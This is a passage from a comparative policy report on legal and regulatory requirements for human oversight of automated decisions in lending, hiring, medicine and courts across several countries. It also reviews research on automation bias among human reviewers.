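The accuracy duty would work better if an individual right backed it. Bee found the car's real owner herself, but no official was obliged to act on her evidence. Notice of the reason and a visit before the cancellation would probably have saved her card at little cost. The Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution told Parliament that the central government already advises states to verify ration cards properly, including in the field.

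A private lender's customer has less recourse than Bee had, because the customer cannot bring the constitutional claim that led to the recheck. If a model rejects her application based on accurate data, she can complain to the lender and perhaps to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman, but neither the Act nor the lending rules require anyone to reconsider it.

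## Singapore's and Japan's guidance on human oversight

When a bank's software rejects a loan application in Singapore or Japan, the applicant has no more right to a human decision than an applicant in India. Both governments rely mainly on guidance to companies. Singapore's guidance is unusual because it gives companies a method for choosing how involved a person should be in a decision, and because the country's financial regulator has added expectations that banks can't easily ignore.

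### Singapore's grid

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a voluntary framework from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, describes three levels of human involvement in automated decisions. A human *in* the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human *over* the loop monitors the software and can take control when something unexpected happens, like a driver who departs from a GPS route. With the human *out of* the loop, the software decides and nobody can override it.

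To choose between these roles, a company rates both the severity and the probability of harm from a decision as high or low, which gives a grid of four boxes. A footnote adds other considerations: whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, whether the person has any recourse, and whether a human could feasibly take part.

The framework works through only one example, an online shop that recommends food. It puts the human out of the loop because customers decide for themselves what to buy, so a wrong suggestion does little harm however often it happens. The same reasoning covers film recommendations, but the result depends on what the company counts as harm. Repeatedly suggesting films about self-harm to a distressed teenager could do much more harm than suggesting a dull film, and the company would have to think of that risk to include it in the grid.

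Loans are harder to classify. A wrongful refusal does limited harm if the loan was for a television, but it may keep a family from buying a home if it was a mortgage. The probability of error also varies, since a model that is accurate on average may often be wrong about people with irregular incomes. On a sensible reading, a person should approve at least the refusals of large loans, and software could handle small loans under supervision. A bank could decide otherwise, because under the framework the definition of harm can vary with the context and companies should weigh the risks against their commercial objectives, which may include cutting costs.

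Medical triage, which decides who sees a doctor first, belongs in one of the high-severity boxes because a patient wrongly sent to the back of the queue could die. The framework's example of a human in the loop is a doctor who gets suggested diagnoses from AI but makes the final choice, and who needs to know which factors the software used and how it weighted them. A nurse should therefore confirm each triage category. But waiting for the nurse could also harm a patient in a crowded emergency department. One solution would be to let the software move patients up the queue without approval but require a nurse to approve any move down.

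The grid is least helpful when harm is severe but improbable, because the framework does not specify whether a low probability can justify removing the human. Two hospitals with the same software could apply the grid in good faith and choose different roles for the human. Using the grid still makes each hospital consider the question before deployment, and the framework advises them to document the answer and review it periodically.

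The framework also advises companies to consider letting people opt out of AI, taking into account the risk to them and the cost of running a parallel process. If a company decides against an opt-out, the framework calls it "prudent" to offer another form of recourse, such as a channel for reviewing the decision. It also calls it "reasonable" to let a human review a fully autonomous decision that may have a material effect on a consumer. A Singaporean lender that followed this advice would give a rejected borrower more than Brazilian law guarantees, though the borrower could not insist on it.

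### What the Personal Data Protection Act requires

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act binds private organisations, but its main requirements concern the use of data. A lender, for example, generally needs an applicant's consent and must tell her why it is collecting her data. It must also have policies for meeting its obligations and give her information about those policies on request.

The PDPC's *Advisory Guidelines on use of Personal Data* (2024) explain how these duties apply to AI that makes or recommends decisions. In one example, a bank that uses AI to help score credit-card applicants writes a policy statement describing the data it collects and how the AI processes them, and gives it to applicants who ask. An applicant can learn from the statement how the bank assesses people in general, but it need not include the reason the bank refused her. The guidelines also cite a 2021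 decision in which the PDPC found that HSBC had met its duties by providing information on how it used personal data and AI to assess credit applications.

The guidelines do not mention a right to refuse an automated decision or to have a human review it. Even providing information about human oversight is optional. For decisions with a higher impact, organisations "may wish to consider whether it is useful" to explain how they have arranged that oversight. The guidelines are not legally binding on anyone, including the Commission.

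As in India, withholding consent gives a borrower little leverage over an automated decision. An employer may not need consent, because the Act's exceptions include using data for "evaluative purposes" and for managing or ending employment.

### How the Monetary Authority's guidelines bind banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026), institutions should meet the expectations in sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and those in sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* describes sections 3 and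 4 as covering oversight and risk-management systems, and sections 5 and 6 as covering controls over an AI system's life cycle and the capabilities an institution needs.

Boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks with clear accountability, and institutions should apply the guidelines in proportion to their risks. Institutions also remain accountable for AI that other companies supply, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. A bank that buys a credit model is therefore still accountable to MAS for it.

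Breaking MAS guidelines is not a crime and carries no civil penalty. But Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains that how well an institution follows them may affect MAS's overall assessment of its risk, and that MAS may require an institution that follows them poorly to take additional measures. For example, if MAS finds that a bank's loan officers cannot override its credit model, it can treat this as a weakness in the bank's controls and tell the bank to fix it. The bank has a strong reason to comply because MAS will supervise it on many other matters for as long as it operates.

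The law firm Linklaters, in *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, judged the draft guidelines less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but still likely to require major compliance work.

Chambers' *Fintech 2026* reports that the draft also proposed judging an AI system's risk by its potential impact, its complexity, and the institution's reliance on it. Reliance here means how far humans take part in or oversee the process. A bank could then try to lower its risk rating by adding an officer who approves whatever the model recommends, much as a nominal human reviewer can take a decision outside laws on solely automated decisions. The draft partly addressed this problem by requiring oversight to account for automation bias and decision fatigue, and to include documented interventions, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions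 in Singapore*. Those records would at least give MAS a reason to question an officer who had never intervened.

None of this gives the borrower a claim of her own. The guidelines can make it more likely that a competent person looks at her application, but she can't use them to demand it. As a supervisor, MAS is mainly concerned with how a bank manages its risks, so it may be satisfied with the bank's controls as a whole even if the bank wrongly refused her.

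### Japan's statute without individual rights

Japan's AI Promotion Act is mostly about promoting the technology. Parliament passed it in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. It sets up a strategy body under the prime minister and requires the government to draw up a national plan. Businesses that use AI must cooperate with government measures, but the Act has no penalties for those that do not. The government can study cases where improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and give the companies involved guidance or advice.

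The AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in April 2024, give more specific advice on human involvement. The guidelines are voluntary and address developers, providers and business users of AI separately. Under their fairness principle, they advise companies to consider including human judgement at suitable points instead of letting AI decide alone. A Japanese bank could follow this advice by having an officer check borderline applications or by having staff test the model for bias, but only the first would involve a person reviewing individual applications.

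Japan's data-protection law lets people see the data a company holds about them and have factual errors corrected, but gives them no general right to refuse an automated decision or have one reviewed. A borrower in Tokyo can have errors in her file corrected but, as in India, cannot require the bank to reconsider a decision based on accurate data.

| Instrument | Force | What a borrower refused by software can demand |
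|---|---|---|
| Singapore: Model AI Governance Framework | Voluntary | Nothing, though it advises companies to offer human review of material decisions |
| Singapore: Personal Data Protection Act | Binding | Information about the lender's data policies; correction of errors |
| Singapore: MAS guidelines on AI | No fines, but backed by supervision; apply in stages from October 2027 | Nothing |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Statute without penalties for businesses | Nothing |
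| Japan: AI Guidelines for Business | Voluntary | Nothing |
| Japan: data-protection law | Binding | Access to her data; correction of errors |

### The case for guidance

Supporters of guidance can point first to how quickly it can be issued and revised. Singapore published the second edition of its framework a year after the first, clarifying what a human over the loop does and adding reversibility and feasibility as considerations. Brazil's AI bill, by contrast, has been in the Chamber of Deputies since March 2025. Singapore also issued a separate framework for AI agents in 2026, and MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether banks need more guidance about them. But guidance meant to change how banks work also takes time. MAS expects the life-cycle controls to be in place by October 2028, ten months after the EU's rules on human oversight start to apply to listed high-risk uses. MAS will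 still have moved faster overall, since the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021.

Guidance can also fit different businesses better than a uniform rule. The ride-hailing company Grab told the PDPC that it made more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. It kept humans out of the loop because nobody could review so many, and a poor allocation usually does little or no harm. This is a good argument against requiring prior approval for every automated decision, but a much weaker one against a right to review, which applies only when someone objects and which most countries limit to consequential decisions. A bank that can afford to assess mortgage applications, for example, can usually also pay someone to review disputed refusals.

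The remaining argument for guidance is that companies will follow it willingly because they can adapt it to their own work. Some evidence supports this, but regulators selected nearly all of the examples. Besides Grab, the framework describes Suade Labs, a seller of financial regulation software that keeps a human in the loop because interpreting the results takes expertise and mistakes would be costly for its clients. According to Computer Weekly, DBS Bank used the grid for its anti-money-laundering model and chose the human-over-the-loop approach. In March 2026 MAS published a toolkit on AI risk developed with 24 financial firms, which suggests that the industry takes the subject seriously.

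In 2024 MAS also reviewed how selected banks manage AI models, and Clifford Chance's *Good Practices for AI Model Risk Management for Singapore Financial Institutions* (2025) describes the good practices MAS reported. These examples show what some banks can do, but not how many do it or what other banks do. To test whether guidance works, a regulator would need to find out, from a representative sample of companies, how many offer human review, how many people use it, and how often the result changes. The published examples don't include this information.

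### The objection that nobody can demand anything

A borrower in Singapore can ask for a bank's policies and have errors corrected, so critics would be overstating slightly if they objected that guidance leaves the affected person with nothing to demand. If the bank's policy promises human review, she may also be able to hold the bank to that promise. But the bank can avoid that risk by leaving the promise out of its policy.

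Supervision, like India's duties, can help people who never complain. That is a good reason to have it, but it doesn't justify leaving those who do complain without a remedy.

The framework's advice on human review makes the objection harder to answer. If most companies already let a human review material decisions, a law requiring this would add little to their work, and if most do not, the guidance is failing the people it was meant to help. Supporters of voluntary guidance could reply that a legal right brings disputes over definitions, deadlines and evidence even for companies that already behave well. Those burdens are real, but a law could limit them by covering only serious decisions and letting companies organise the review in their own way.

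The gap matters most outside finance. MAS supervises banks that lend to consumers, but no equivalent supervisor checks how employers use AI to screen job applicants. Under the grid, wrongly rejecting an applicant would probably count as a serious harm, but an employer doesn't have to use the grid.

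## Duties to supervise systems, and decisions only a human may make

Some of what Singapore and Japan only recommend is compulsory in South Korea. Since 22 January 2026, its AI Basic Act has required companies that supply AI for lending, hiring, medicine and other listed fields to have people supervise it, whether or not anyone complains. Some rules elsewhere go further and allow only a person to make certain decisions, though software may help. Canada applies such a rule to the most serious decisions of federal departments, China to the decisions of judges, and Brazil to the decisions of judges and doctors. India's Supreme Court has proposed the same for Indian judges.

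Both approaches could protect a loan applicant or a defendant who never learns that software was involved. However, the Korean duty may not apply to the organisation that makes the decision, and when a decision is reserved for a human, that person may simply sign off on the software's output.

### The fields and duties in South Korea's Act

Under the AI Basic Act, a system is high-impact if it operates in a listed field and is likely to endanger, or significantly affect, life, physical safety or basic rights. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, divides the fields into those where the main concern is safety (energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices and transport) and those where it is people's rights (hiring, loan reviews, healthcare allocation, public services, the assessment of schoolchildren and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations).

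Article 34 requires the supplier of a high-impact system to manage its risks, plan how to explain its results as far as the technology allows, and protect users. The supplier must also assign people to manage and supervise the system, and must keep documents showing the steps it has taken. An enforcement decree requires the supplier to keep these documents for five years and to publish the main points, including the name of a supervisor. Digital medical products, nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships are exempt from some or all of these duties if they comply with their own sector's laws.

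A company that resells a system without significantly changing it can rely on the developer's work on risks, explanations and user protection. It cannot rely on the developer for human supervision, Eichen notes in an article for the privacy association IAPP. Both companies therefore need their own people who can intervene.

### What the ministry means by supervision

The Act does not define human supervision. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *High-Impact AI Business Operator Duty Guideline* (2026), which is not legally binding, says that nobody has to watch a system around the clock. The supplier can choose continuous or exceptional intervention, depending on the risk, and can give the job to existing staff. Most importantly, the supplier should clearly define when a person should intervene and give that person the power to do so immediately.

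Under the guideline, the supplier should set criteria for intervention during development and provide a way, such as an emergency stop, to halt the system or change how it works. Once the system is running, the supplier should regularly inspect it for errors and declining performance, and train people in what it can and cannot do. The guideline also borrows the three roles from Singapore's framework, in which a human is in, over or out of the loop.

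A sample form in the guideline suggests that a person should step in when, for example, the software is 85 per cent confident of a result but the supplier has set a minimum of 95 per cent, or when the software reports that it cannot judge. It also suggests that a person should approve any financial transaction of 1 billion won (about US$670,000) or more before it goes ahead.

The guideline gives a working example from Britain's National Health Service, where software extracts information from about 54 million paper prescriptions and other documents a month. A person checks only those for which the software's confidence falls below a set level. This works well for smudged handwriting, which often lowers the software's confidence. It would help less with a false match like the one that led to Bismillah Bee losing her ration card in Telangana, because a wrong match made with high confidence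 triggers no alert. The same is true of a credit model that underrates people with seasonal incomes but reports high confidence, so the regular inspections matter as much as the emergency stop.

### Hospitals, employers and banks as "users"

Article 34 binds "AI business operators", meaning those who develop and provide AI and those who use a developer's AI to provide AI products or services. The ministry reads this definition narrowly because it was worried about burdening every industry that uses AI. According to Park, the ministry's guideline on identifying high-impact AI excludes businesses that use AI internally or give their customers only the results. Such a business is a "user", which the Act defines as someone who receives an AI product or service. A hospital that diagnoses patients with software it has bought is therefore protected by the Act as a user and has no duty to supervise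 the software.

Park illustrates the effect with hiring software that passes from its developer to a reseller and then to a company with jobs to fill.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act, as the ministry reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the software | Has duties | Has duties |
| Reseller | Has lighter duties | Has duties |
| Hiring company | Has duties | Protected as a user |
| Job applicant | Protected | Not protected |

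The Act defines "affected persons", a group that includes the applicant, but only its article on impact assessments gives them much protection. That article requires suppliers to "endeavor" to assess a system's effects on basic rights in advance, and they face no penalty if they do not.

In Kim Seong-yi's interview *The Rights of the "Affected person"* (2026), Chang Yeo-kyung, who runs the Institute for Digital Rights in Seoul, calls the exemption of users the Act's biggest problem. Chang gives the example of a public body that used AI in recruitment. When asked why it had rejected a candidate, it would say only that a system bought from a company had given the candidate a B. Chang adds that a patient harmed by a misdiagnosis cannot demand an explanation from the hospital.

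That criticism of the AI Basic Act is fair, but the Personal Information Protection Act fills part of the gap. Under it, an applicant rejected by software alone can ask the employer for an explanation. A patient diagnosed with the help of software probably cannot ask for one, because a doctor also took part in the diagnosis.

The ministry's reasoning would also apply to a bank that runs a credit model it bought and tells customers only whether they got the loan. If a bank builds a model for its own use, the duty might fall on nobody, because the Act defines a developer as someone who both develops AI and provides it.

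The exemption is open to dispute. Eichen reads "AI business operators" to include organisations that use off-the-shelf AI to provide services, which could describe a bank or a hospital. The ministry's duty guideline gives this reading some support. In answer to a question about a company that buys a system and merely operates it, the ministry writes that AI-using operators must also plan for risks. Park's reading is better supported for now, because it rests on exclusions that the ministry wrote specifically to settle who is covered. But neither guideline binds a court, and a judge could decide under the Act's wording that a bank with an automated lending service is an operator.

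If the ministry is right, the people who must supervise hiring software work for the companies that sell it. They can test the software, set its thresholds and build the emergency stop, but they do not normally see the applicant's file. The employer sees the file but has no duty under Article 34 to use the controls.

CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, asked the ministry to separate developers' duties from those of companies that build AI into their own services, and to treat only the final recipient of a service as a user. Otherwise, developers have to protect business customers that may have more control over the system than the developers do. Park would divide oversight by type of risk. For decisions about rights, the organisation that makes the final decision would have to put a human in the loop. For safety systems, the developer would monitor the loop so it could act in an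 emergency. A presidential council on AI has already called for amendments to the Act.

Vietnam's AI law, No. 134/2025/QH15, which took effect on 1 March 2026, gives deployers duties of their own. It treats an organisation that uses AI in its professional or commercial work as a deployer. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can supervise it and intervene, and the deployer must keep that intervention possible. A Vietnamese employer that uses such a system to screen job applications therefore can't leave supervision entirely to the company that sold it the software, but it could comply without having a person read each application.

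### How a human decision-maker can end the duty

Whether a system in a listed field is high-impact also depends on how serious its effects could be, which the supplier must assess. The ministry's draft test covered how essential the affected right was and how much the AI increased the risk, while allowing for the system's benefits and social acceptability, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025). The ministry published its final guideline on the day the Act took effect and revised it a week later, as Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026) records.

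In South Korea, whether a system is high-impact often depends on human involvement in the final decision. Eichen explains that a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the decision. High-impact status is more likely if the reviewer merely approves the output. This resembles the British test of meaningful human involvement, but in South Korea it is only one factor and does not apply in every field. For medical devices, high-impact status depends on the device's class under a separate law.

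According to Park's summary of the guideline, hiring software is high-impact only if it makes the decision entirely by itself, and health services are high-impact only if medical staff cannot actively intervene. The test for loans is wider and covers certain reviews that AI significantly affects. The ministry has said that few systems other than highly autonomous cars currently qualify, and that the rules target future risks.

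There is a sensible reason for this. An employer whose recruiters read every application already provides more human attention than Article 34 demands, so requiring supervision as well may seem pointless. But the duties on explanations, risks and record-keeping that come with high-impact status also disappear, and these would still be useful to an applicant whose recruiter had read her file with the software's low ranking beside it.

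The test also creates a practical problem for suppliers, who must assess their systems before providing them. Suppose a company sells the same hiring software to two employers. At the first, recruiters read every application and use the ranking as one piece of evidence. At the second, the software sends the rejections. The software is high-impact only at the second, but the supplier may not know how either employer uses it. The supplier can ask the ministry to confirm whether the system is high-impact, though Eichen notes that the answer would not bind a court.

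Following the duty guideline closely can take a system outside the guideline's scope. One of its sample texts describes a system that sends decisions with serious effects, such as approving or refusing a loan, to a human expert for final approval. A lender's software that worked this way might no longer be high-impact, provided that the expert really examined each case. Its supplier could then stop preparing the documents that an outsider would need to check whether the expert had done so.

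### Canada's final human decision

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets its requirements according to the consequences of a decision. A federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels. These range from Level I, for decisions with little or no effect that are easy to reverse, to Level IV, for decisions with very serious and irreversible effects. At Levels I and II, software may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must take part at specified points in the process, and a human must make the final decision.

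Unlike in South Korea, adding an official does not end the department's other duties, because the directive also covers software that only assists.

The weak point is the questionnaire, which the department fills in itself. If the department reports strong enough safeguards, the method takes 15 per cent off the system's score. A system that starts just inside level III can therefore drop to level II, where software may make the decision alone. Safeguards such as testing for bias reduce the risk of a wrong decision, but they do not ensure that an official considers the affected person's case. Departments must at least publish their assessments, so outsiders can challenge the answers.

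Suppose a department used software to help decide whether people still qualified for a disability benefit. Losing the benefit could do lasting harm, so the system should reach level III under the Canadian rule, and an official would have to make each final decision. But a final human decision did not protect Bee, because officials in Telangana had less work if they accepted the software's result. The Canadian rule would help a disabled claimant much more if the official had to give reasons for agreeing with the software as well as for disagreeing.

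### Judges in China, Brazil and India

China's Supreme People's Court issued its opinion on judicial AI in December 2022. Under it, AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Judges may use its output only for reference, and they remain responsible for their decisions. Anyone using the courts' AI tools may also stop at any time.

In Brazil, Resolution 615/2025 of the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, allows judges to use generative AI as support. It forbids them to let AI make judicial decisions without the judge's guidance, interpretation, verification and review. It also bans tools that make users wholly dependent on a proposed result they cannot change or review. The resolution is more demanding than the Chinese opinion because it describes the work a judge must do.

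In June 2026, India's Supreme Court released draft rules on the use of AI in courts. ThePrint's *AI in courts* (2026) reports that AI could act only in an "assistive capacity" and could not replace judicial officers in deciding questions of law, fact or justice. The judicial officer alone would be responsible for a decision made with AI's help. The draft also provides for human supervision, training and regular audits.

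India and China differ more in how their courts work than in their written rules, which in both countries forbid AI to replace the judge. ThePrint contrasts India's caution with China's "smart courts", where it sees AI playing a substantive part in deciding cases. Chinese courts have been encouraged, and in some cases ordered, to develop AI tools, and Shanghai's system recommends sentences based on past cases. Reforms in 2013 and 2014 also cut the number of judges from 200,000 to around 120,000, while the number of cases has risen. A judge with many cases waiting has a strong incentive to accept a ready-made recommendation, even though the opinion calls it a reference.

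### Doctors in Brazil

Under Resolution 2,454/2026 of Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine, AI is only a support tool and the doctor has final authority over diagnoses, treatments and prognoses, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). AI systems may not communicate any of these directly to patients. The resolution took effect on 26 August 2026, while the country's general AI bill was still pending in the Chamber of Deputies after missing a vote planned for May.

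The ban on direct communication makes the reservation easier to enforce. If a clinic's app tells a patient that she has cancer before any doctor has spoken to her, she has evidence of a breach. A doctor could still read the software's conclusion aloud without examining it, but the patient would at least have someone to question. The rule probably has less effect on general chatbots that people consult at home, because the council regulates doctors and medical practice. It may also cause delays where doctors are scarce, since patients could have to wait for a doctor to pass on a result the software produced in seconds.

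| Rule | What only a human may decide | What software may do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Final decisions at impact levels III and IV | Recommend | Binding on federal departments |
| China: Supreme People's Court opinion | Court cases | Provide results for reference | Official policy for courts |
| Brazil: Resolution 615/2025 | Court cases | Support the judge, who must verify and review its work | Binding on courts that the council oversees |
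| India: draft court rules | Questions of law, fact and justice | Assist | Draft released in June 2026 |
| Brazil: Resolution 2,454/2026 | Diagnosis, treatment and prognosis | Support the doctor, but not inform the patient directly | Binding on doctors |

### A judge who signs an AI-drafted ruling

Suppose a bank sues a borrower over an unpaid loan. Software reads the file, proposes that the bank win, and drafts a ruling. The judge signs the draft unchanged.

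The judge formally decided the case, because the draft had no legal effect until the judge signed it, and the Chinese, Brazilian and Indian rules all make the judge responsible. But these rules also forbid replacing the judge with AI. Software cannot sign a ruling, so that prohibition would be almost meaningless if a signature were always enough to show that the judge had decided. The rules must therefore allow that a judge can sign a ruling without having decided the case.

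A judge may still have made the decision even if software wrote the ruling. Judges have long signed rulings that their clerks drafted, and few people would say the clerks decided those cases. If the judge read the file, concluded that the borrower owed the money and then asked the software to write this up, the judge made the decision. It is harder to say who decided if the judge saw the software's proposal first, then read the file and agreed. The proposal may have influenced what the judge looked for, but the judge could still have rejected it. A judge who read only the draft relied on the software to establish the facts.

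A useful test is whether the judge knew enough about the case, apart from the draft, to notice a serious mistake in it. For example, if the software overlooked a receipt in the file for the final repayment, a judge who had read the file could catch the omission, but the draft alone would give no reason to suspect it.

Brazil's resolution comes closest to this test, because verifying a draft requires comparing it with something else. India's wording also suggests such a test, since a judge who never looks beyond the draft has left the questions of fact to software. The Chinese opinion is easier to satisfy formally, because a judge who accepts every recommendation can still claim to have used each one only for reference.

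Even a judge who has personally decided a case may sign software-drafted reasons that played no part in the decision. The judge might have found the borrower's evidence unconvincing, while the software produced an argument about a clause in the contract. An appeal court would then examine the argument about the clause and never learn what had persuaded the judge. A clerk's draft can have the same fault, but the judge can ask the clerk why a point is there and get an answer from someone who worked through the file. A single model may also draft rulings for hundreds of judges, so its mistakes about the law can spread much further than a clerk's.

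The borrower will find it hard to prove any of this, because the signed ruling looks the same however the judge reached it. In Brazil, judges may choose whether to disclose in a ruling that generative AI helped write it, but the court's internal system must automatically record that AI was used. That record would help an auditor find AI-drafted rulings, but the auditor would also need to know whether the judge had opened the evidence and how often the judge changed a draft to learn whether the judge had checked them. India's draft requires disclosure of AI use in legal filings, which tells the judge how the lawyers used AI but doesn't tell the borrower how the judge used it.

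A borrower who loses in court can usually appeal, whether a judge or software wrote the ruling. Someone rejected by a bank or an employer is worse off in this respect, so approving a software's decision without reviewing it may do less harm in a court than elsewhere. But an appeal is a safeguard only if the appeal judges read the file themselves. If they start from a summary by the same software, they may miss the same evidence.

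## What makes human review meaningful, and whether it works

A lending officer who signs whatever the software proposes may have the same title and legal powers as one who studies every file. For the review to be meaningful, a reviewer needs information about the case, the competence to judge it, enough time, the authority to change the result, and freedom from penalty for changing it. A reviewer who lacks one of these may get little use from the rest. For example, an experienced officer with full authority can't notice a missing payslip in a file she has no time to open, and having enough time doesn't help her if she loses a bonus whenever she departs from the software's score.

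### What regulators spell out

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of draft guidance from the ICO, the British regulator, lists criteria for meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, be able to influence it, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data behind the result. These criteria apply to every decision. Spot checks are not enough because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement either. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part.

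| Part of meaningful involvement | What a lending officer needs | Is it in the ICO's draft criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The applicant's file, the score and the factors behind it | Yes |
| Competence | Training in where the model tends to go wrong | Yes |
| Time | Long enough to read the file | No |
| Authority | Power to approve a loan that the score rejects | Yes |
| Freedom from penalty | No worse appraisal for disagreeing with the score | No |

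The two omissions matter because an employer can supply the other three parts on paper. A bank can write authority into a job description and send staff on a course without changing their daily targets. The ICO had earlier advised organisations not to penalise reviewers for overriding the software, as Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, recommends assessing a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Capacity could include time, and independence could include freedom from penalty.

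South Korea's test of "substantive human intervention", as Ius Laboris words it, implies most of these parts without listing any of them. The science ministry's guideline on high-impact AI mentions training and the power to intervene, but only for staff of the company that supplies the system. Neither specifies how long a recruiter must spend on an application.

The ICO applies almost the same criteria to someone who reviews a decision after a person objects to it. This implies that a token review would not satisfy the British right to human intervention, although guidance cannot settle the question definitively. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the reviewer should see all the data the system used and consider any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation must act within a month, or three if the request is complex.

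All this is still a draft. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the ICO is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which it would take into account when enforcing the law.

Applying the criteria has already revealed a pattern in hiring. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review them all, but studies the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. Only the successful candidates had a meaningful human review, although the rejected ones needed it more. The ICO's evidence came from employers who took part voluntarily, as SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance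 on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes, so practice elsewhere could be worse.

### Seventy-two seconds

Suppose a lender requires one officer to approve 400 cases in an eight-hour day. Without breaks or phone calls, she has 72 seconds for each case. If reading an application and checking a payslip takes six minutes, she can review only 80 cases a day, and the lender needs five officers to review all 400.

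The officer has even less time for review if rejecting a result takes longer than accepting it. In Telangana, officials who rejected the software's result had to supply reasons and evidence. Suppose accepting a result takes 30 seconds and overriding it takes ten minutes. The officer can then override at most 29 of her 400 cases, or about 7 per cent, and still finish them all that day. If the software is wrong in 40 cases, she will have to accept at least 11 wrong results to finish, even if she recognises every error.

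Review on request is much easier to staff. If the software decides alone and one applicant in 20 objects, the same officer has 20 cases a day and 24 minutes for each, but nobody reviews the other 380 decisions.

The policy scholar Ben Green similarly told the Financial Times that human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025).

### Green's case against oversight mandates

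The best-known critique of these rules comes from Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, a survey of 41 policies. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow algorithms in serious decisions on condition that people oversee them.
2. This protects the public only if the overseers can recognise an algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
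3. The evidence suggests that people cannot do so reliably.
4. The presence of an overseer makes a faulty or controversial algorithm easier to adopt, and helps agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm.
5. Policies that require oversight therefore give false assurance and can legitimise algorithms that governments should not be using.

Canada's requirement that a human make the final decision at the highest impact levels fits the first premise well. Brazil's right to review fits it less well, because it does not make human oversight a condition of using the software. The second premise assumes that the overseer's job is to improve accuracy, which is only one reason to have an overseer. The fourth premise is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe which algorithms a government would have rejected if it could not promise human oversight.

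Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review that case through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. The proposal does not call for removing people from decisions, but it shifts the burden of proof to the agency. At present, an agency in most countries can satisfy an oversight rule by appointing someone, without showing that the person ever catches an error.

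### What the experiments found

The third premise depends on experiments. In an early one, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked 554 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend or miss a court date. Some saw an algorithm's risk score. They still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone, and they could not tell when it was likely to be wrong. The score also pushed their estimates of risk upwards about 26 per cent more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones.

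Professionals also follow bad advice. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was AI. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 82 per cent to 46 per cent, while the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

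*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether AI errors mislead doctors who have been trained to use AI. The 44 participants had all completed a course on using it. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for those who received only sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

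Both medical results compare good AI advice with bad, so neither shows how the participants would have done without AI. Part of the gap in performance comes from losing useful help. The Pakistani trial still gives regulators reason to be cautious about relying on training, since its doctors had more of it than most loan officers are likely to get.

The experiment closest to this comparison's loan and job applicants is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made a series of hypothetical hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory system and others from one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not stop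 the discrimination.

In three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) found no evidence that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. This weakens the idea that officials are especially deferential to software, but it offers less reassurance about human review, because an officer who defers equally to a colleague and a computer still misses the computer's mistakes.

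*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) divides the causes of automation bias into the system's design, which its developer controls, and individual, motivational and organisational factors. The EU's AI Act nevertheless gives the developer the duty to make reviewers aware of the bias. The developer can put a warning on the screen but doesn't control organisational factors, such as whether a bank gives an officer 400 cases a day.

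### From the laboratory to the office

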